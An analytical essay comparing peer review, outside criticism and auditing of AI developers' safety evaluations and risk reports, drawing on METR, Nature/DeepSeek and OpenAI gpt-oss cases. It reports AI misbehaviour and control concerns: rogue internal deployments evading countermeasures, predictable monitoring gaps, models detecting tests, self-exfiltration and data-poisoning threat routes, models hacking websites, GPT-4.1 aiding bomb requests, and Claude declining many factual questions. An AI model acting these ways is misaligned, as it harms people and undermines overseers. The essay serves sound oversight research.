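# Who should review AI developers' safety evaluations and model cards: fellow specialists, outside critics or public auditors

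## What is reviewed, and three ways of reviewing it

Companies that train AI models, called developers, run safety evaluations to test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly, or whether the safeguards around it work. One evaluation might measure how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, and another might test whether it could do a junior researcher's job. Developers publish the results in documents with names like model card, system card and risk report. People outside the company, such as customers, regulators and other researchers, learn much of what they know about the model's dangers from these documents.

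The developer picks the tests, runs them, interprets the results and sells the model, which is an obvious reason to want someone else to review the work. It is harder to decide whether the reviewers should be specialists from the same field who send their comments to the developer, critics who work uninvited from public material, or auditors who answer to the public.

### From model cards to risk reports

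The model card is the oldest of the documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, with nine suggested sections: basic details of the model, its intended use, the factors that might change its performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about uneven error rates rather than catastrophe. Commercial face-analysis systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this came out only after the systems were in use. They therefore wanted developers to break results down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

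Meta introduced system cards in 2022, reasoning that a single model rarely works alone. The same image classifier might help to flag harmful content in one product and rank posts in another, and a card about the classifier would not show that difference. *AI System Disclosures*, published in 2024 by the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), accordingly defined a system card as a disclosure about how a whole AI system performs a task. Developers now mostly use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably for the document they publish with a new model to describe it and report its safety evaluations.

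The contents of these cards have varied a lot. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from public sources. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, its hardware or how it built the dataset. NTIA complained that readers of such documents have trouble telling whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

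A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Each report has to identify the threat models, meaning the specific ways a model might cause harm. It then gives evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describes the safeguards, estimates the risk that remains with them in place, and explains why the benefits justify that risk, if Anthropic thinks they do. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval.

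Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under this policy, lists three ways it goes beyond a system card. It covers security and safeguards as well as the models. It covers all the company's models, including those that only staff use. It also gives an overall risk level for each category, such as "very low" for automated research and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel chemical and biological weapons.

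Anthropic reached this format in steps. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report for the company on one danger, that its deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assessed the same danger in a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company-wide report followed, at more than 100 pages, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). That is roughly a hundred times the length of the original model card. The length is a burden on reviewers, but the change from model card to risk report probably matters more, because reviewers who mostly checked measurements must now also decide whether those measurements support the conclusion.

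### The chain from test to conclusion

In one example from the February 2026 report, Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development in fields where very fast progress would be dangerous, including AI research.

1. The test: Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model, given three months of improvements to the tools around it, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher.
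2. The result: according to the report, none of the 16 thought so.
3. The interpretation: the model is far from being able to do all the work that research in these fields requires.
4. The conclusion: the risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low.

The survey was one of several pieces of evidence, but it mattered more than a poll of 16 colleagues normally would because the automated tests were becoming less informative. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the ceiling on most tasks in one internal suite. On another, Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the model scored below 0.6, and it scored 0.613. Anthropic conceded that its claim was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete evaluations.

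The most prominent outside reviewer of these reports is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free access to models that they provide.

METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section and found trouble along most of the chain: a small sample and poor framing in the test, a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no" in the result, and an argument that skipped the case of a model that speeds research up a great deal without fully automating it. (METR accepted the conclusion anyway, on other evidence.)

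Some of these faults are easier to see than others. Anthropic printed the number 16, so any reader could object to the sample size. A reader who knows the subject well could also notice the gap in the argument from the text alone. But a reader who sees only "none of the participants" cannot detect the miscounted answer, which one participant had left blank. How much a reviewer can catch therefore depends on expertise and access, and the forms of review differ in both.

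### Peer review, outside criticism and audit

Four questions separate the forms. Who reviews? What do they see? Who receives the review? And who decides whether to publish it?

In peer review, specialists from the producer's own field read the work, and their reports go back to the producer, who can revise before publication. At scientific journals, the familiar case, an editor chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper. AI developers publish their own system cards and risk reports, so if a reviewer finds the argument weak, no editor can reject the document, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem.

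An outside critic examines a developer's documents or released models uninvited, usually from public material, and publishes whatever seems worth publishing. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for example, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report. Without needing inside access, he noted that the report's coverage stopped a month before publication, which he considered quite a long gap now, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body that can request an external review, had not requested one.

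An auditor is an outside body that checks claims or practices against stated criteria, with access to non-public information, for people other than the developer. An auditor must be able to say which criteria the developer met or failed, whereas a peer reviewer can simply say that an argument is unconvincing.

"Public auditor" can mean a state body, such as a regulator with its own inspectors, or a private body that reports publicly, as an accounting firm does when it signs an opinion on a listed company's accounts. Both count as public auditors here because people outside the audited company get the result.

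| | Who reviews? | What do they see? | Who receives the review? | Who decides on publishing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Specialists from the developer's field | The draft, plus whatever the developer supplies | The developer, in time to revise | Usually the developer (at a journal, the editor) |
| Outside criticism | Anyone who chooses to | Public documents and released models | Everyone at once | The critic |
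| Audit | A state or private body applying stated criteria | Non-public records as well as public ones | Regulators, investors or the public | The auditor, or the law or contract behind the audit |

Few real arrangements fit just one of these types. Anthropic has committed to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. This resembles an audit in having written commitments to check against. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and picks the reviewer, the review covers procedure, not whether the risk judgments were right, and the clause that sets it up contains no commitment to publish the result.

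METR's work on Anthropic's 2025 pilot report mixes these kinds of review more thoroughly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. Anthropic sent METR a draft on August 20, 2025. METR's specialists commented on it, asked for more evidence, and got some of it in writing and some in conversations with staff. Both sides revised their texts over the following two months. This part of the process was peer review, but METR also saw non-public material, including the passages that Anthropic (2025) removed from the public version, which is closer to what an auditor sees. METR published its review on the same day as the report. Before publication, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes.

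The arrangement still lacked an auditor's criteria. METR grouped its comments by whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous, where it disagreed and what Anthropic should do to reduce risk. These four headings are sensible, and Anthropic uses them in its current policy, but they only list topics for a reviewer to discuss, without defining what would count as a failure.

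If a developer repairs a fault during a private review, readers of the final documents may never learn of it. METR partly addressed this problem by changing its practice in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews. It did the same for the automated-research section, and advised readers to start with its review of the original text. Anthropic can still revise before publication, but the criticism of the earlier version remains public.

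### Reviewing an argument and building an independent assessment

The reviewers discussed so far start from what the developer wrote. An evaluator (an organisation that tests models or reviews safety evidence, in any role) can also ignore the developer's argument and construct its own. METR explained the difference when it released the 2025 review. In an independent assessment, METR would build the case for risk or safety itself, whereas in the review it criticised evidence and arguments that Anthropic had laid out. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists its risk assessments and its reviews of developers' assessments under separate headings.

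The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar distinction in its guidance on third-party assessments, which it sorts by purpose.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, and the Forum describes three ways to do it. The assessor can rerun the tests, which is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. The assessor can ask whether the tests measure what they should, for instance whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Or the assessor can follow the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion, looking for faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. For the staff survey, the assessor would poll the staff again, ask whether staff opinion is a good measure of a model's research ability, or ask whether "very low" follows from the staff's answers.

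Robustness means testing the model with methods the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. Supplementation, the Forum's remaining category, means outsiders provide skills the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for internal use. This is useful, but it adds to the developer's testing and does little to check it. The Forum's guidance does not cover auditing.

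The Forum calls the step-by-step check of a developer's reasoning a "holistic review", but METR used "holistic" for the opposite, an assessment that the evaluator builds from the ground up. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are holistic only in the Forum's sense.

Each approach has a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a reviewer who works from documents sees safeguards as the developer designed them, which may not be how they operate. METR said of its 2025 review that it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the process. An independent assessment relies less on the developer's reasoning, but it costs more and needs deeper access, so it can make the evaluator more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

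METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the clearest example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR chose to examine whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. The companies could hold back their own non-public information, and any of them could have silently left partway through, but they had no right to approve the final report.

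The two kinds of work can also follow one another. A reviewer can point out that a developer asked too narrow a question, as METR did about research that AI speeds up without fully automating, but identifying the gap does not answer the wider question. METR has since published its own assessment of that subject, covering the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026.

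## The case for review by specialists who report to the developer

A faulty safety evaluation usually produces an ordinary-looking number. A model may score low on a biology test because it refused to answer and the grader marked the refusal as a mistake, or because the testers gave it weaker tools than an attacker would have. A high score on a test of facts about pathogens may reflect general knowledge of microbiology and show little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Supporters of specialist review argue that people who have built such tests know to ask about these faults, which an intelligent outsider may miss when reading the results.

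The Frontier Model Forum wants anyone who reviews test methods to understand both how evaluations work and the danger under study. Such a reviewer checks whether a test measures the right ability, which tasks or kinds of user it leaves out, and whether its scoring and statistics are sound. For example, a test might assume that every user is an expert, or be so hard that a model would become dangerous well before passing it. Few people can judge all this, and many of them work for developers.

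Reviewers also need material that a developer can't safely publish. As the Forum points out, a full description of a safeguard can help someone bypass it. The data that makes a model better at biology can too. A reviewer bound by a nondisclosure agreement can read both. A developer will probably also be franker with a reviewer who comments privately, and more willing to share an unfinished draft.

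The draft matters because the Forum considers method reviews most valuable early, when the developer can still redesign the tests. When a critic finds a bad test in a published system card, the developer may use a better test next time, but people are already using the model. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall it.

Specialists can miss errors even when they know where to look, and experimenters have measured how many planted errors journal reviewers miss. But specialist reviews in 2025 changed what developers tested and published.

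### *Nature*'s review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described it in an unreviewed preprint. It submitted the work to the journal *Nature* on February 14. Eight reviewers commented over several rounds, according to SCMP's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025), and *Nature* published the paper in September with the full exchange between reviewers and authors. A *Nature* news story, reprinted as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, described R1 as probably the first major large language model to go through peer review.

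The press had reported in January that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It conceded that R1's base model had learned from web pages, and the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) states that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

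DeepSeek did not release the training data, so readers cannot check this claim directly. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the AI platform Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he couldn't be 100% sure it was true, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's output. The review got DeepSeek to commit to a specific claim, but work outside the review did more to make that claim believable.

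The exchange also covered contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions and the model repeats the answers. DeepSeek said it had deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admitted that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may still be contaminated.

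The safety material is probably the clearest gain. According to SCMP, DeepSeek first gave details of the risks its models pose in this paper. The team compared R1 with other developers' models on six public benchmarks. It also tested 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English, ran tests in more languages, and tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The team took most of the public benchmark scores from a leaderboard in April 2025, two months after submitting the paper, so it must have added or updated at least that comparison during the review. It also made smaller edits, toning down language that described the model in human terms and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data.

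Still, none of the five parts of the safety report deals specifically with biological weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek sorted its own questions under discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and mostly measured whether R1's answers were acceptable rather than how much they would help a capable attacker. Review by eight people did not produce an assessment of catastrophic risk, perhaps because journal reviewers judge the claims a paper makes, and this paper was about teaching a model to reason. The argument over standards also continued after the review. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic who had written a commentary on the study's rigor and governance asked what standards should apply to a large model published as a scientific achievement.

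*Nature*'s editors nonetheless urged other developers to follow, in an editorial titled "Bring us your LLMs". They wrote that none of the most widely used language models had faced independent review at a journal. They also said that developers were "marking their own homework" by choosing benchmarks that showed their models at their best, and that they published too little about risks. The editors thought review would help to establish whether the models do what their makers claim, and could reduce some of the risks. *Nature* has an obvious interest in receiving such papers, but its objection to developers marking their own work is a good one. A developer that submits to a journal lets the editor choose the reviewers and accepts that the paper may be rejected.

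The obvious objection is that the review came far too late to check whether DeepSeek should release R1. *Nature* published the paper seven months after DeepSeek submitted it and about eight months after DeepSeek released the model. By then people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, and OpenAI had used a later version, R1-0528, as a comparison for its own work.

### A review that finished before the release

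OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, including to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack before release, as the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes. It rewarded copies of the larger model for complying with dangerous requests and trained them further on biology or on hacking exercises. It then tested whether they reached "High", a danger threshold in its own safety framework, and concluded that they did not.

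METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this method. They read an early draft of the paper describing it, along with unpublished details of the training data and transcripts of test runs, and questioned the researchers for an hour. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini. According to METR (2025), OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the recommendations. The reviewers could therefore influence the experiments as well as the write-up.

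ProtocolQA, one of the biology tests, illustrates why expertise matters. Each question describes a laboratory procedure with a serious mistake and the bad result, then asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. METR inferred that the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. It asked OpenAI to check the test more thoroughly and to train the attack version of the model on similar material.

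An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also built training data by having o3 insert errors into biology procedures, and added a test, TroubleshootingBench, based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. Someone without METR's background would have seen four scores and had little reason to single out the one for ProtocolQA.

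The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent. It separated refusals from wrong answers in its results, showed how scores rise when the model gets more attempts, spelled out its assumptions about an attacker's money and skill, and replaced an out-of-date virology test. It also published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

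- One was to let the model make several attempts at each task, and keep the best, across all the evaluations. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little from full reruns.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
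- The last concerned users who turn to an open model when a closed one refuses. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to measure how much the open model would add. OpenAI answered that closed models had mostly not refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious ones.

The replies about extra experiments are ordinary judgments about what the results would add, and another specialist could reasonably disagree. Keeping ProtocolQA also seems defensible, since METR had asked OpenAI to strengthen and justify the test. But "out of scope for this release" is a reason to make a change later and doesn't show that the existing criteria are sound. OpenAI published no reasons for declining the other eight recommendations, although METR did receive reasons for those of its own that OpenAI declined.

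That list held 17 items. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own table has eight. They probably disagree about METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High, which OpenAI's appendix lists as implemented and METR marked as only partly addressed. OpenAI had told METR that it decides holistically, weighing test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

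This was the most important of METR's requests, because readers can learn little from a test result unless they know what result would have counted as dangerous. METR had the expertise to notice the gap and the access to ask about it privately, but it asked twice without getting an answer it could check.

METR was able to publish its complaint, which most journal reviewers cannot do. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, saying that drafts are confidential. METR's conclusions stayed in the post, but the deletion matters especially for this kind of review, because outsiders would need to compare the two versions to see what the reviewers achieved.

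The gpt-oss review answers the objection about speed, at least for a narrow job. Specialists read the method and recommended changes, and OpenAI made many of them before the release. This was possible partly because the specialists could start on the method while OpenAI was still trying it out on another model. Developers could let reviewers start this early on most evaluations, so much of the review would not have to fit into the release schedule.

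OpenAI gained some of the speed by limiting what the reviewers could ask for. It told them to recommend only changes that it could make within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. The guidelines also limited recommendations to ways of drawing out dangerous abilities and to additional evaluations. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out more of the model's ability, but only two of its six for additional evaluations, which presumably take longer. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. It also did not consider an actor with more funding than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the result for others to use.

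Even on this timetable, one comparison went out of date. SecureBio also tested the model, comparing it with DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the strongest open model available. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out afterward, and OpenAI had to redo the comparison internally. Wider reviews still take longer to reach the public. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in late October and early November. Journal review is too slow to inform a release, but the gpt-oss case shows that specialist review can be fast enough if the developer starts early and the reviewers accept a narrow scope.

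### Rival developers as testers

Anthropic and OpenAI tried another arrangement in June and July 2025. Each ran its own alignment evaluations, which test for harmful tendencies in a model's behaviour, on the other's public models. They exchanged results to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings, then both published their findings on August 27. In the Forum's terms this was robustness testing, because neither company was reviewing the other's documents. It is still relevant to the argument from expertise, because few people have tools like the ones the two companies used.

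Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) noted in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that developers do much of the work on alignment evaluations internally and publish it late or not at all. They argued that this leaves blind spots. A tester has to invent a situation, give the model a role and tools in it, and decide what counts as bad behaviour. There are far too many ways to do this for one team to explore.

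In the largest part of Anthropic's work, a Claude-based agent invented situations and played them out with four OpenAI models in thousands of long conversations. Another Claude model scored the results, and staff read some of them. The reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they often gave detailed help with requests about bombs, terrorist attacks or buying nuclear material, and in most cases a simple, direct request was enough. Every model except o3 also showed some tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

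OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided false statements but made the models less useful.

OpenAI also found mistakes in its own measuring tools. In one jailbreak scenario the Claude models had appeared weaker than o3, but the gap closed once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have made this correction. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions used prompts that human testers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the Claude models may have done well partly because the attacks were not designed for them. OpenAI pointed this out, and both companies warned readers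 not to treat the results as exact comparisons.

The exercise changed less than the gpt-oss review did. Every model in it was already on the market, so neither company could use the results to fix a model before release. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and it pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August. This is useful confirmation, since independent testers with different tools reached similar conclusions, but OpenAI did not name a serious problem that was new to it. It did value Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those in which a model might report its operator's wrongdoing to the press. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught Anthropic about limitations in its own models.

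Rival developers also get limited access. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's own tools didn't suit the interface that o3-pro required. It also had to skip any evaluation that depends on reading a model's private reasoning. The reviewers of gpt-oss, who were not competitors, saw unpublished training details that OpenAI was unlikely to give Anthropic. Competition makes a rival unlikely to go easy on the other company, but it creates its own conflict of interest.

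### A reviewed paper and a running service

A different objection is that reviewers approve a paper while the public uses a product. DeepSeek's results show how far apart the two can be. On its official service, software first checks each conversation against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek's team reported results with and without this filter:

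| | With the filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score on HarmBench, a public benchmark (higher is safer) | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 8.5% | 25.2% |
| Refusals on the same questions | 27.3% | 5.6% |

DeepSeek attributed the low HarmBench score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Still, R1 is much less safe when downloaded and run without a filter than when used on DeepSeek's website, and one safety score could not describe both. DeepSeek recommended that other companies running R1 add a similar filter, but it can't make them.

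OpenAI had the same difficulty in mind when it called the gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card, since other people would build the systems. In the cross-evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the developer API, with some filters outside the models relaxed, and Anthropic cautioned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT. For example, GPT-4.1 was willing to help with an attack, but the product around it might have blocked the answer.

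Reviewers can answer part of this objection by asking for results for each form in which people will use the model, as DeepSeek supplied. They can also ask the developer to state exactly which version it tested, which matters when a new version comes out before the review. However, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, a review of methods cannot catch faults that appear only when the tests run, and a review of the safety argument may miss later changes to the system.

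So a good paper review provides evidence about a model and a set of tests, but someone still has to test the filters and monitoring in operation. Specialists who report to the developer can do that too, if it gives them access. METR staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in a project published in March 2026. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same with OpenAI's internal monitoring in a project published that October. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

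## The case for criticism by outsiders who owe the developer nothing

The specialists who reviewed gpt-oss had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could recommend and publish. An outside critic works without such limits and without access granted by the developer, so the developer can't narrow the critic's questions, delay the answers or punish a harsh review by withdrawing access.

Critics can compare companies, which is hard for a reviewer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement with one of them. They can also respond quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Within two days researchers complained that the access was far narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

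Several outside critics have found serious faults in publicly available material, although people often doubt that such critics see enough to find anything important. The critics have had more trouble getting developers to act.

### Close readings of evaluation reports

In a 2025 AI Lab Watch post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the dangerous-capability results published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies reported scores, often high ones, and then declared the model safe enough without explaining why the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 did well on biology tests, sometimes better than human experts, and OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But it did not explain why it thought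 o3 had not reached that point, or what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't say what crossing one would mean. It also changed its account of a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that scores were so high that it no longer considered these tests a valid way to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it left this out and reported only that the models were below the threshold. Someone who reads these documents as they come out can notice the change, which isn't visible from the Claude 4 document alone.

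METR later asked OpenAI for the same explanation during the gpt-oss review and never got a clear answer. The fault concerns probably the most important question about these reports. Stein-Perlman found it from public material, and METR did not get it fixed even with its access.

Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies' elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable tools, instructions and enough attempts. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts per task and got about 0.72. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests hadn't shown that its model lacked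 dangerous hacking abilities, although this turned out to be true.

These examples show that developers sometimes badly underestimate their models, but not how often. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked them because the public material doesn't allow a systematic check. Anthropic had also warned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

Nobody who identified themselves as speaking for the three companies joined the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong. Stein-Perlman wrote there that he didn't expect test results to change companies' decisions much. Google DeepMind had rescored its test before he wrote. OpenAI later published how gpt-oss's scores rise with more attempts, but METR and the other invited reviewers had asked for that.

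Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in his newsletter thezvi, dealt more with the reasoning than with the tests. Anthropic had rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and it supported the rating with eight numbered claims. Mowshowitz accepted several and rejected two:

- Anthropic thought it somewhat likely that it could limit the damage if a model had bad tendencies across many situations and nobody knew. Mowshowitz answered that if nobody had noticed such tendencies, Anthropic's picture of the model would be badly wrong, and it probably wouldn't have prepared for them.
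- Anthropic thought that eight specific routes to disaster covered the danger well enough. One was a model copying itself out of the company, and another was a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz found the list useful. But he argued that a company's plans for dangers it has already thought of tell readers little about how it would handle one it hasn't.

He was inclined to call the risk medium.

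Mowshowitz also criticized Anthropic's automated monitoring, which skipped any step in which a model used no tools, on the theory that such a step can't do harm. He objected that a monitoring system should never have gaps that a model can predict, and suggested random checks that could cover any output. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a model going wrong. Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 test runs, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

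Mowshowitz acknowledged that some of the supporting claims were hard for an outsider to evaluate. Model 2 was an unreleased internal model, and he had to guess how far ahead it was, whereas a reviewer with access could have asked. He presumed it was several releases ahead for internal purposes, but a reader who commented on his review took the same passage as a sign of a disappointing improvement.

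A larger difficulty is that a critic can't see what the developer left out. Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing failures. For example, a fault in the training of Claude Mythos Preview let the model's private reasoning influence its reward in 5.1% of training episodes, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Mowshowitz praised the company for disclosing such failures voluntarily. But Anthropic called them a "representative sample" and redacted other material, so he couldn't tell whether what it left out was worse. His review records no reply from Anthropic.

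Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, argues that tests for bad tendencies are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear, partly because models can probably detect when they are being tested.

### Missing and late system cards

An outsider can point out that a developer has failed to publish a document, even though an invited specialist would have nothing to review. In the spring of 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* compared this conduct with a commitment to the Biden White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases".

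The commitment had no clear deadline, so Google arguably kept it even though it published late. But for weeks, outsiders didn't know whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities or what it had found. It is unclear how much the complaints influenced Google's eventual decision to publish.

The missing system card for GPT-4.1 looks worse in hindsight because the model readily helped with dangerous requests when Anthropic tested it that summer. If OpenAI's own tests had found the same thing, OpenAI could have told customers months earlier in a system card.

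Critics also track changes to safety pledges. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model comes near a danger limit. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz noticed a smaller change in which Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts.

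A company can rewrite a pledge without breaking it, and sometimes has good reasons to. But a reviewer who checks whether the company follows its current policy may find that it fully complies, even though the policy has become weaker. An outsider who kept the old version can publish what changed. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes, and its index mentions no company that has done so.

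### Scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions on topics from training data to risk tests and whistleblower policies. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public material, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and every company then had a chance to object.

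The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. A reviewer who read only one company's card could not find this pattern. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by other researchers, makes a narrower comparison of the same kind, checking chemical and biological test results against a reporting standard called STREAM.

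The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cites Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. But Wan and colleagues also made the test harder. They wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. They did find real reversals, such as AI21 Labs no longer publishing how much computing power it used for training. But the averages can't show how much of the fall comes from the companies and how much from the harder questions.

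The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence that developers respond to outside critics. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) found that 14 developers agreed to publish reports for the May 2024 edition, and that each disclosed new information on about 16 questions on average. In 2025 companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 answers after seeing their first scores, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. Eight of the 13 companies now say how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of those disclosures. But only seven of the 23 companies they approached in 2025 agreed to write a report, half as many as the year before, so the index's influence may be fading. It is also slow to produce, and the 2025 edition took the team a year.

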